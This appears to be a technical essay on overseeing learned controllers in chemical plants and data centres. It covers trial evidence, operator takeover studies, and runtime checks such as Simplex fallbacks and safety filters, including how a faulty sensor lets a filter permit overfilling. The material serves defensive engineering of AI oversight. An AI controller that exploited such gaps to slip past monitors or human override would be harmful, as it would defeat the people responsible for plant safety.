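Operators may leave a controller running because it behaves well or because they hesitate to interrupt an attempt at a world first, so a record of "no manual takeover" is not enough to show that the controller behaved well. A plant can reduce this doubt by telling operators in writing that they may stop the controller without asking and won't be blamed for it. It can also record each time they considered stopping it.

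An unbroken run also leaves the switch back to the old controller untested, and that switch can itself upset the process. Suppose a learned controller has held the example tank 0.1 m above its normal level for an hour while the old PID controller sat idle but kept adding up the error. With the gains used earlier, the integral term has grown by 36 percentage points and the proportional term adds 5. An outlet valve that stood at 50% therefore jumps to 91% at handover. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the idle controller tracks the actual valve position so that its first output equals the present opening. This protection is easy to configure, but engineers can forget it, and the way to check that it works is to make the switch.

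At Yokkaichi, switching back to ordinary DCS operation means that a person adjusts these two valves by hand again, because they have no other automatic controller.

### Several controllers at Fadhili

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses learned control on a larger scale. Its acid gas removal unit washes natural gas with an amine solution, which absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and then uses steam to drive those gases out so the amine can be reused. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned controllers, which it calls agents, now run the core of this process. They were trained with the same algorithm used at Yokkaichi.

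The early stages were also similar. Yokogawa built a simulator, trained the controllers on it, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's existing DCS and its safety functions. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press article that closely follows the vendor's account, engineers used the simulator to check stability and behaviour near operating limits under many disturbances. They then extended closed-loop control across the unit one subsection at a time, in three phases.

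Adding controllers one subsection at a time makes problems easier to trace. If the amine flow starts to swing the day after a new controller goes live, the engineers know where to look first. But each addition also changes the plant for the controllers already running. As an illustration, since neither account explains how the agents divide the work, one controller might set the steam and another the amine flow. The steam controller may have run well for months while operators kept the amine flow high. When the second controller reduces that flow, the amine carries more acid gas per litre, and the steam controller has to handle conditions it has not met on the real plant. Four controllers that operators can switch on and off separately have 16 combinations, and a rollout in a fixed order tries only five of them, including the one with everything off.

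At Fadhili, Yokogawa reports 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions. It calls these results initial and said in October 2025 that a detailed evaluation was still under way. It has not given a baseline period or the number of running hours. Neither account mentions an advisory stage like the one at Yokkaichi, though there may have been one. The public evidence for Fadhili consists of simulator tests, a cautious rollout and promising early figures from the vendor.

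### Google's data centres

Google's cooling plants went through the same transition earlier, at the operators' request. In 2016 the system only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes groups of neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted the building's energy overhead. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. The team turned the recommendations on and off in a live data centre and reported that cooling used up to 40% less energy with them on.

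Two years later the system controlled the cooling directly. Operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safeguards for the new arrangement:

- The software discards any action in which it has low confidence.
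- It checks the remaining actions against limits that the operators defined, and the local control system checks them again on site.
- It monitors continuously for broken limits.
- The cloud software and the physical plant stay in constant communication.
- If the controller breaks a limit, the system automatically moves to a neutral state.
- The transfer is gradual, to avoid a sudden change.
- Conventional rules stand ready as the fallback.
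- A human override beats any command from the controller.

Half of the items on the list concern leaving automatic control. Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30% better after nine months. The team planned to widen the range later. Each widening would give the controller more authority, and experience within the old range is little evidence of how the controller would behave outside it.

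Evans and Gao had promised a publication explaining how the system worked. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), published six years later, is the closest to what they promised. It describes tests with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, of a similar algorithm at two other sites. Every five minutes, the controller predicted the energy use of up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, and used the predictions to choose one.

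The existing rule-based controller ran each plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator on Trane's side flipped a switch. The rule-based controller took back control automatically if the learned one broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action. Google or Trane could also disable the learned controller by hand at any time, but only Trane could switch it back on. This is sensible because anyone should be able to stop the controller easily, but the people responsible for the equipment should decide whether to restart it.

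The live trials revealed problems that a review on paper would probably have missed. The building managers and engineers had drawn up 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable but had never needed to write a complete list of limits. Some limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others prohibited things the old controller did routinely, which the engineers noticed by comparing the two controllers' decisions.

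The networks had also learned to ignore the settings they were supposed to choose. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict the recorded energy use well from weather and load alone. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as physics and past data suggested it should. A controller with this defect can pass a test that replays past data, like the one at Yokkaichi. The Yokkaichi controller was less likely to have the defect because it had trained on a simulator, where it could try different valve positions.

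To measure savings, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and rules that engineers had tuned beforehand, for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a mixed-use building. The daily switching also tested the handover dozens of times. However, the team retrained the networks every day, so the savings came from a series of slightly different control laws.

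These savings are much smaller than the 30% and 40% from the data centres. Differences in the buildings and in the plants' initial efficiency could explain the gap, but so could the stricter comparison. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites Google's 2016 result, and warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use for judging another site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not accept the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. This distinction hardly matters for supervision, since trained networks determine which action looks best in both systems.

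### What a clean run proves

Thirty-five days without a failure sounds like a lot. How much it proves is a matter of simple probability. If failures occur at random with a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of getting through $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The usual convention is to rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives, the 95% upper bound, satisfies

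$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

| Time without a failure | Upper bound per hour | Equivalent to one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours (35 days) | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 8,760 hours (1 year) | 0.00034 | 4 months |
| 35,000 hours (4 years) | 0.000086 | 16 months |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 0.00001 | 11 years |

The first row shows that the 35-day run alone cannot rule out a failure every 12 days, not that the Yokkaichi controller would have failed that often. Four years of use are much stronger evidence, but they still don't demonstrate a rate of 0.00001 failures per hour, the best that safety standards commonly let a designer assume for an ordinary control system. Demonstrating that rate would take 34 years without a failure, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 54 years.

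Even these bounds depend on assumptions that a real plant only partly meets. One is that somebody defines failure in advance and notices every case. At Yokkaichi the published criteria were manual takeovers and off-spec product, so a near miss that worried an operator but led to neither would not count. Another assumption is that the controller and the plant stay the same. After a change of version, at least some of the hours must be collected again. Four calendar years that include maintenance shutdowns also contain fewer than 35,000 running hours. Thirty-four similar columns could provide the required hours in one year, but only if they behaved alike and shared one control law, which rules out training a separate controller for each column.

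Publicized trials can also make controllers look more reliable than they are, because plants are more likely to publicize successful ones. If 20 plants each ran a controller that failed every 12 days on average, about one of them would complete 35 days without a failure by luck.

The constant rate is the hardest assumption to defend. The first run at Yokkaichi took place in January and February, so it could not reveal a weakness that appears only in summer heat. The following year covered all the seasons, so it added more than its length suggests. Rare upsets are harder to cover. If a sudden loss of steam pressure happens once in ten years on average, a 35-day run has about a 1% chance of including one, and even a four-year run has a 67% chance of including none. A controller that fails every time steam pressure drops could therefore complete either run without a recorded failure.

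One could reply that the average failure rate would then be low anyway, at about one in ten years. That is true, and the bound of 3/T remains correct as a statement about the average. But an upset also puts demands on the operators and the equipment, so the controller would fail just when the other layers are under most strain. What the safety engineer wants to know is the chance of failure given the upset, and this depends on the number of upsets rather than the number of hours. After $n$ upsets without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that chance is

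$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

One survived upset gives a bound of 95%, which is practically no information. Three give 63%, ten give 26%, and it takes about 30 to get below 10%. (This assumes that the upsets are alike and independent.)

Instead of waiting decades for upsets to occur, engineers can deliberately create mild ones during the trial, such as a small step in feed or steam, when extra staff are in the control room. The worst upsets still have to be tested in the simulator, despite its known weaknesses. A trial report that lists each upset, how the controller responded, and every practised return to manual control would be more useful than a total of trouble-free hours.

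### The four cases side by side

| Case and stage | Who checked | Evidence | Who or what could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi: simulator and review | Yokogawa and plant engineers | Simulated runs, replays of past data, checks on live data | Engineers, by sending it back to training |
| Yokkaichi: advisory mode, six months | Operators | Accepted settings and the column's response | Operators, by not entering a setting |
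| Yokkaichi: closed loop, from January 2022 | Operators and plant engineers | 840 hours without takeover or off-spec product, then almost a year, then more than four years of reported use | Operators, with the off switch; interlocks stayed active |
| Fadhili: simulator | Yokogawa | Response to simulated disturbances | Not stated |
| Fadhili: closed loop, one subsection at a time | Detailed evaluation under way in October 2025; evaluator not named | Preliminary savings | Existing safety functions; operators' powers not stated |
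| Google data centres: advisory mode, 2016 | Operators | Live test with recommendations on and off | Operators, by not acting on the advice |
| Google data centres: closed loop, 2018 | Operators, plus software in the cloud and on site | About 30% better efficiency than the historical baseline | Operators at any time; automatic failover |
| Google and Trane buildings: closed loop, 2022 paper | Google, Trane and the building managers | Alternating-day tests, with 9% and 13% savings | Google or Trane by hand; automatic return; only Trane could restart |

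## Can operators supervise the controller once it runs by itself?

After the trial, the project engineers move on to other work, and the control-room crew has to supervise the controller along with everything else on its screens. The work involved depends on which of four jobs the plant has given the crew.

| Job | What the operator must see | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The proposed setting, the present state, the predicted result | What the plant would do under this setting and under the obvious alternatives |
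| Watch and intervene | Trends of level, flow and controller output, with targets and limits | What good control looks like, including moves no person would make |
| Respond to alarms | Which limit is close, and how fast the plant is approaching it | The right response, and how to recognise a false reading |
| Take over after a failure | Actual valve and pump positions, recent history, what has failed | How to run the unit by hand |

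Approving each action is practical only if the controller acts infrequently. The tank's operator would have to approve 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour shift, at one every ten seconds. The German heating network would need 160 approvals, and the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, with an adjustment every 15 minutes, would need 32. Even a manageable number of approvals adds work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an experiment in which computer assistance made the overall result worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too.

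When the controller runs in closed loop, the crew usually does some mix of the other three jobs. How well it can do them depends heavily on how quickly problems develop in the plant.

### A time budget for the tank

With the largest net inflow, the tank's level goes from the alarm at 2.6 m to the trip at 3.0 m in 200 seconds. Suppose that a competent operator, busy with another unit when the alarm sounds, works through it like this:

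| Step | Time taken | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and open the tank's display | 30 s | 2.66 m |
| Check that the level reading is real | 60 s | 2.78 m |
| Decide whether the controller, the pump or the feed is at fault | 60 s | 2.90 m |
| Select the feed valve and command it to close | 15 s | 2.93 m |

The valve also takes time to close. If it takes 40 seconds, and the inflow was 0.012 m³/s against an outflow of 0.008 m³/s, the level rises for another 13 seconds and gains about 1 cm. The operator avoids the trip with less than half a minute to spare, and one phone call or one wrong guess about the cause would use up that time.

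Response times also vary between operators. If, for illustration, half of all responses took less than two minutes, one in ten took more than four, and the times followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), about one response in five would come too late to prevent the trip. With ten minutes available instead of 200 seconds, fewer than one in 500 would be late. HSE's typical figure of one operator failure in ten therefore looks optimistic for this tank, especially since it also has to cover wrong diagnoses.

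Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. Safety engineers commonly want an operator to have at least ten minutes to respond to an alarm before they count that response as a layer of protection, although companies set their own minimum. The tank's operator has much less time than that, so the trip has to provide the protection, though the operator may still prevent an unnecessary shutdown.

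The engineers could give the operator ten minutes' warning by slowing the rise. If a safety filter kept the pump flow at 0.0107 m³/s or more whenever the level was above 2.6 m, the largest net inflow there would fall by two thirds, and the operator would get the ten minutes as long as the pump still worked. Lowering the alarm would not help, because with the level rising at 2 mm per second, the alarm would have to be set at 1.8 m. That is below the normal level, so it would sound all day.

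Supervision is much more realistic on a slow process. If the tank had a cross-section of 60 m² instead of 2 m², and nothing else changed, the level would take 100 minutes to go from alarm to trip. The operator could compare the transmitter with a second gauge, send a colleague to look at the pump, ask the process engineer about the controller's behaviour, and still cut the feed with an hour left. The butadiene column, with its 15-minute adjustments, is probably closer to this slow case, though a sudden loss of steam could leave much less time.

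### The hardest work with the least practice

Having time to respond helps only if the operator notices the problem and knows what to do about it. In a paper mainly about the process industries, Bainbridge argues that automation undermines both abilities. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, mostly abnormal situations. The operator therefore gets the hardest part of the job but loses the routine work that used to provide practice for it.

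Operators who only watch a controller lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and oscillates. Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. On the original tank, corrections of 0.001 m³/s for every 0.1 m of error, made every 100 seconds, soon settle the level. If an out-of-practice operator makes corrections five times as large, the level goes from 10 cm too high to 15 cm too low, then 22 cm too high, then 34 cm too low. The operator must then work out whether a fault in the plant or the corrections themselves are causing the swings.

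An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge to find this out. An operator taking over from a failed controller doesn't get that preparation, and on the tank has 200 seconds.

People are bad at watching a controller continuously. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If a learned controller makes one dangerous move a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will be on duty for such a move about once every five years, after thousands of uneventful hours. An old remedy is to require operators to write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they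 are.

Good control can also hide a developing fault. If the tank's outlet pump is wearing out, a controller that requests slightly more flow each week keeps the level steady until the pump can't deliver any more. Until then, an operator who watches only the level sees no problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give an example from aviation: the autopilot of a Boeing 747 compensated for a gradually failing engine until it no longer could, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A display of requested pump flow against actual flow would reveal the worn pump, as would an alarm on unusual requests.

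Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a plant installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the operator has no good basis for rejecting a particular decision. She proposed that the computer should decide by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. A neural network does not meet that condition, and the operators at Yokkaichi hesitated to overrule theirs. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

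In her paper, she argues from other people's studies and does not measure how much worse an operator becomes when monitoring. Later researchers tried to measure this.

### Experiments on taking over

Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, under ten levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked questions about what was on it, to measure situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next).

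The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when the computer helped propose strategies. They missed the most boxes under fully manual control. The experiment is a fair test of how people share a fast task with a computer, but ten-minute trials cannot show what happens to a skill over years, and dealing with moving boxes is a poor substitute for running a distillation column. Earlier research, in which an expert system took over a navigation task, had linked low awareness to slower decisions after the system failed.

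In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. It tested the lumberjack effect, the idea that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with the results. A correlation of +1 means that the measured result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

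| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages support the effect, but not every experiment did. Awareness did not change in four experiments and improved in two. The method counted only whether a difference was statistically significant, so a plant manager cannot use the correlations to predict how many seconds or errors to expect.

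The effect looked strongest where automation moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in that comparison, but only two of its six experiments appear to have measured that performance. If the finding is right, it applies to advisory mode as well as closed loop, because a controller that recommends a valve position has already chosen the action. An operator who types in the recommended position may not be practising how to decide on one.

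Critics have objected that most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant and found no support for the lumberjack effect. In a separate exchange over the same question, they argue that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree, so researchers should build knowledge from complex settings instead of predicting operators' performance from simpler ones.

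Wickens and colleagues accept that the field needs more studies with professionals, but they dispute what this experiment tested. The automation was a computerised system for working through procedures, and it never failed. The fault was in a valve in the plant's pressure relief system. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it may have missed a real difference. It did not measure routine performance, and it measured awareness by whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings currently were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased.

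For a learned controller, the most useful distinction is whether the equipment or the controller failed. If the tank's feed valve sticks open while the controller works normally, the controller helps by pumping harder, and the operator has time to deal with the valve. If the controller itself requests the wrong flow, the operator loses that help and must first realise that the controller is at fault. The nuclear experiment involved a broken valve and working automation, so it gives little reason to expect that a crew could handle a faulty controller.

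### AI advice in a simulated control room

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, simulated the control room of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, with 80 alarms and some irrelevant ones added as a distraction. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, most of them taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked with on-screen procedures alone, and the other 25 also had an AI system that diagnosed faults and recommended actions.

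The AI system had two parts. A probabilistic model built from the plant's physical equations detected the fault and gave a range for the correction, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning picked a value within it. For example, when a tank's nitrogen supply ran low, the model gave a range of 4 to 7 m³/h for the flow and the controller picked 5.6. If the controller picked a value outside the range, the operator saw only the range.

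The average times were as follows. They are presumably in seconds, since each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes.

| Fault | First action, without AI | First action, with AI | Corrective action, without AI | Corrective action, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen source fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

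The participants with AI started sooner in the first two scenarios, and both differences were statistically significant. For the corrective action, only the difference in the second scenario was significant. The temperature fault, the most complicated, produced no significant difference on any measure of performance. The clock may have started before the first alarm, so these times cannot be used directly to set the time allowed for the tank. Still, trained students often needed several minutes to correct a fault on an unfamiliar plant, and their times varied widely even with AI. In the second scenario, times with AI averaged 155 seconds, with a standard deviation of 169 seconds.

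There is only thin evidence that the system reduced workload, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that it did. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants with AI reported less frustration, and their heart rate was somewhat lower, though that difference was of borderline significance. The groups showed no difference in awareness on a questionnaire after each scenario, but participants with AI scored lower when questioned during the scenarios. The researchers suggest that over-reliance explains the lower scores, since people who work through the full procedure learn more about the situation.

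Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) appear to report the same experiment in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, so their paper adds detail more than independent confirmation. They write in the abstract that awareness increased, but in their results it was lower in the group with AI. Eye-tracking data from 17 participants showed that those with AI looked more at its suggestion than at the procedure. The AI made people faster, but the final consequences for the simulated plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

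The AI system also gave good advice throughout, so the experiment measured the benefit of working automation and some loss of awareness. It did not test whether participants would have caught a bad recommendation, which matters most for a plant with a learned controller.

It is unclear how far the students' behaviour carries over to professionals. *Novices as models of expert operators*, a study from the American nuclear regulator's human-performance test facility, concludes that student novices can help identify safety problems related to workload. It leaves automation to future research, so it does not show whether students and professionals lose awareness in the same way. Experienced operators know the plant better, but they may also trust the automation more because they have seen it work for longer.

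No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had professional operators supervise a closed-loop learned controller and then made the controller fail. A plant with a training simulator could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. The controller would take a wrong action after ten minutes for half the crews and after several quiet shifts for the other half, and the trainers would record how long each crew took to notice.

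### Displays, drills and manual running

The usual reply is that operators lose awareness and skill because of how plants are run. Three changes could each help with a different part of the problem. Better displays would show what the controller is doing, drills would preserve the skill of responding, and regular manual running would preserve the skill of control.

A good display for the tank would show the level, the target, the inflow, the requested and delivered pump flows, and a prediction of the level over the next few minutes. MPC already computes this prediction. A neural network that maps measurements straight to a pump flow does not, so the software must run the network against a simulated tank to produce one. That prediction can have the same errors as the training simulator, so it should appear next to the measured level, where the operator can see when the two differ.

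The evidence that displays help operators supervise automation is mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that making automation's activity visible helped operators when it controlled individual components. Their third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedures. A learned controller for one pump resembles the component-level automation, while the coordinated controllers at Fadhili may be closer to the procedure-level kind. Bainbridge made the more basic objection that operators won't watch a display of something that rarely goes wrong, and that a computer able to calculate the correct values can also compare them with the actual ones and sound an alarm.

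Software could also monitor the operator. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on the simulated plant's readings, alarms and operator actions, and report that it predicted participants' success or failure with 95.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants failed. If only one in twenty did, a model that always predicted success would be 95% accurate.

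Drills have a clearer effect on the time budget. The tank's operator spends 120 of the 165 seconds checking the reading and finding the cause. A crew trained to cut the feed first and investigate afterwards could finish in about 45 seconds, with the level still below 2.7 m. Bainbridge calls this buying time with overlearned responses, and says it requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator. However, a response simple enough to drill is often simple enough to automate. If cutting the feed is always right at 2.6 m, a second automatic cut-off can do it and isn't subject to fatigue. The human response is worth keeping where cutting the feed is usually but not always right, for instance because it would upset the unit upstream.

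Drills also cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. To prepare operators for other failures, Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. An exercise for a learned controller could freeze the level transmitter at a believable value, or replace the network with one trained under a bad reward, without telling the crew. Some exercises should require the crew to switch the controller off and others to leave it running, so that crews don't learn to stop it whenever they are nervous.

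Running the plant by hand is the most direct way to address the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. The amount of practice depends on how many decisions the operator makes, not on how long the session lasts. Half an hour on the tank, with a correction every 100 seconds, gives 18 decisions, while half an hour on the butadiene column gives two. On the column, a whole shift by hand every month or so, with 32 adjustments, would do more good than a few minutes a day. An operator who joined that plant after 2022 may never have run the two valves by hand through a winter storm, and would not learn how to do so from a calm shift in May.

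Running the plant manually uses more steam, makes the process less steady and takes staff time, and these drawbacks are greatest where the controller is best. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her reasoning is sound, and the meta-analysis gives some support to the idea that people perform worse after a breakdown when the automation was more complete. But none of these experiments compared crews who kept up manual running for years with crews who did not, so the evidence doesn't show whether one manual shift a month is enough.

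### Giving the upsets to software

Some engineers would rather automate the handling of abnormal situations too. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested this at the technology centre of SABIC, a chemical company. A general-purpose language model supervised the ordinary control loops of a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which is a long-established benchmark. The model received the information an operator would have and could change setpoints, switch on prepared protective controls or order a shutdown, but it could not move valves directly. A separate program checked every proposal, including by simulation, before it took effect. Even with that check, this is close to the kind of AI-driven control that the American and Australian cyber-security agencies warn about.

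Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each. Basic control alone tripped the plant in 15 of the 39 runs. The main version of the language model kept the plant within limits in all 39, as did conventional advanced control designed by experts. A simple table of rules, with the same information and the same checks, did equally well in the 15 dangerous runs. The language model was better at diagnosis. It identified the cause in all 15 of those runs, while the rule table identified it in two.

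The comparison did not include human operators, so it cannot show that software handles upsets better than a trained crew. The rule table's success suggests that engineers can protect against many known upsets with logic that a person can read. The language model is not obviously quicker than a person either. In the one decision that Alhazmi describes in detail, about three minutes pass between the alarm and the action, which would leave 20 seconds on the tank.

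## Which checks can software make while the controller runs?

A few lines of ordinary code can check each command before it reaches the pump, even when commands come every ten seconds, which is too often for a person to approve each one. The code can keep commands within fixed limits, switch the plant to a trusted controller, replace a dangerous command with the nearest safe one, or warn that conditions no longer resemble the training data.

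### Fixed limits

The simplest check limits the value of a command and how fast it may change, whatever the network outputs. The hazard review led to a minimum pump flow of 0.008 m³/s for the example tank. The code could add a maximum of 0.012 m³/s and let the flow change by at most 0.0001 m³/s per decision. The butadiene column at Yokkaichi also runs inside rule-based limits.

A rate limit can also delay a correct response. If the inflow jumps to 0.012 m³/s while the pump is at 0.008 m³/s, the pump needs 400 seconds to catch up. By then the level has risen by about 0.4 m, which is the full distance from the alarm level to the trip level. The engineer can avoid this by letting the pump speed up quickly and slow down gradually.

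The larger weakness of a fixed limit is that it doesn't account for the plant's current state. A pump flow of 0.008 m³/s is harmless at a level of 1.8 m with average inflow, but at 2.8 m with high inflow it leads to a trip within two minutes. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested this problem by pairing each of 15 commands with two equipment states, one in which the command should be allowed and one in which it should be denied. For example, opening the inlet valve of a mixing tank is fine when the tank is 50% full and wrong when it is 96% full. A deterministic check that receives only the command gives the same answer in both states, so it must be wrong in one of them.

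The judges in this test were four language models, not learned controllers, and nobody executed the commands on real or simulated equipment. Without the equipment state, no model judged more than three of the 15 pairs correctly in any run, and the few successes came from random variation between answers. One model allowed everything and another denied everything. With the rules and the state supplied, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. A program that applied the rules got all 15, but the same rules had defined the right answers. All the state values were clean and current, so the test did not cover stale or faulty readings. For a plant, this means that the check needs live measurements, and that ordinary code is a better judge than a language model wherever someone can write the rule down.

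### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture uses the plant's state to decide which of two controllers runs it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a fallback controller designed for safety, and a decision module that switches between them. The idea dates from the 1990s, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process control.

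The engineer works out the recoverable states, those from which the fallback controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. The software must switch to it before the plant leaves those states. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the plant can move in one time step.

Suppose the tank's level must stay below 2.9 m, which leaves 10 cm before the trip. The fallback runs the pump at 0.012 m³/s, enough to match the largest inflow. If the pump takes 60 seconds to speed up from 0.008 m³/s, the level rises 6 cm, so the fallback can recover from any level up to 2.84 m. The level can rise 2 cm in one ten-second step, so the software switches to the fallback at 2.82 m.

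The German heating network and the buildings that Google and Trane controlled also have automatic fallbacks, but these normally take over only after a measurement crosses a limit. A Simplex switch acts earlier because it allows for the time the fallback needs.

The software needs a separate rule for returning control to the network. In the traditional design, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the fallback stays in control permanently. The paper adds a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe action. If the tank's network regained control as soon as the level fell below 2.82 m, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds. Waiting until the level fell to 2.4 m would prevent that.

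Simplex depends on knowing what the fallback can do. For the tank, working this out takes three lines of arithmetic, but a complicated plant may need a complicated fallback that nobody can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks at run time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains a similar approach, in which the software repeatedly simulates what the fallback would do and can return at any time to the last trajectory it found safe. Both approaches need a good model of the plant.

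Poor knowledge of the fallback also narrows the whole system's operating range. If the engineer can show only that the tank's fallback works up to 2.5 m, the learned controller can't use levels above that. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this loss for mobile robots by switching between several fallback controllers, each suited to different conditions (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*).

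### A filter for the tank

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes only the commands that would break a limit. Some researchers call this shielding. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or modifies individual actions, from Simplex, which transfers control.

Let $u$ be the net inflow, which is the measured inflow minus the pump flow. The level then follows

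$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt}=u.$$

The filter allows a net inflow only if

$$u\le \alpha A\,(h_{\max}-h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. Dividing by $A$ shows that the level can rise no faster than $\alpha(h_{\max}-h)$. If $g=h_{\max}-h$ is the remaining gap, then

$$\frac{dg}{dt}\ge-\alpha g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g(t)\ge g(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}>0.$$

The gap can shrink for ever without closing, so the level never reaches $h_{\max}$. This is true for any sequence of commands from the network, including the worst one. When the network requests a net inflow $u_{\text{req}}$, the nearest allowed value is simply the smaller of two numbers:

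$$u=\min\big(u_{\text{req}},\ \alpha A\,(h_{\max}-h)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.002$ per second and $h_{\max}=2.9$ m, the limit on net inflow at a level of 2.6 m is 0.002 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.0012 m³/s. If the inflow is 0.012 m³/s and the network sets the pump flow to 0.008 m³/s, the net inflow would be 0.004 m³/s. The filter cuts this to 0.0012 m³/s by raising the pump flow to 0.0108 m³/s.

Now let the level sensor read 0.2 m low. The filter calculates the gap from the reading, so it allows

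$$u\le \alpha A\,\big(2.9-(h-0.2)\big)=\alpha A\,(3.1-h).$$

The mathematics is still correct, but the filter now keeps the level below 3.1 m, which is above the tank's trip level of 3.0 m. If the network keeps pushing against the limit, the true level passes 3.0 m while the screen shows 2.8 m. Only a trip with its own sensor stops the rise. An alarm on the faulty transmitter would sound late, at a true level of 2.8 m.

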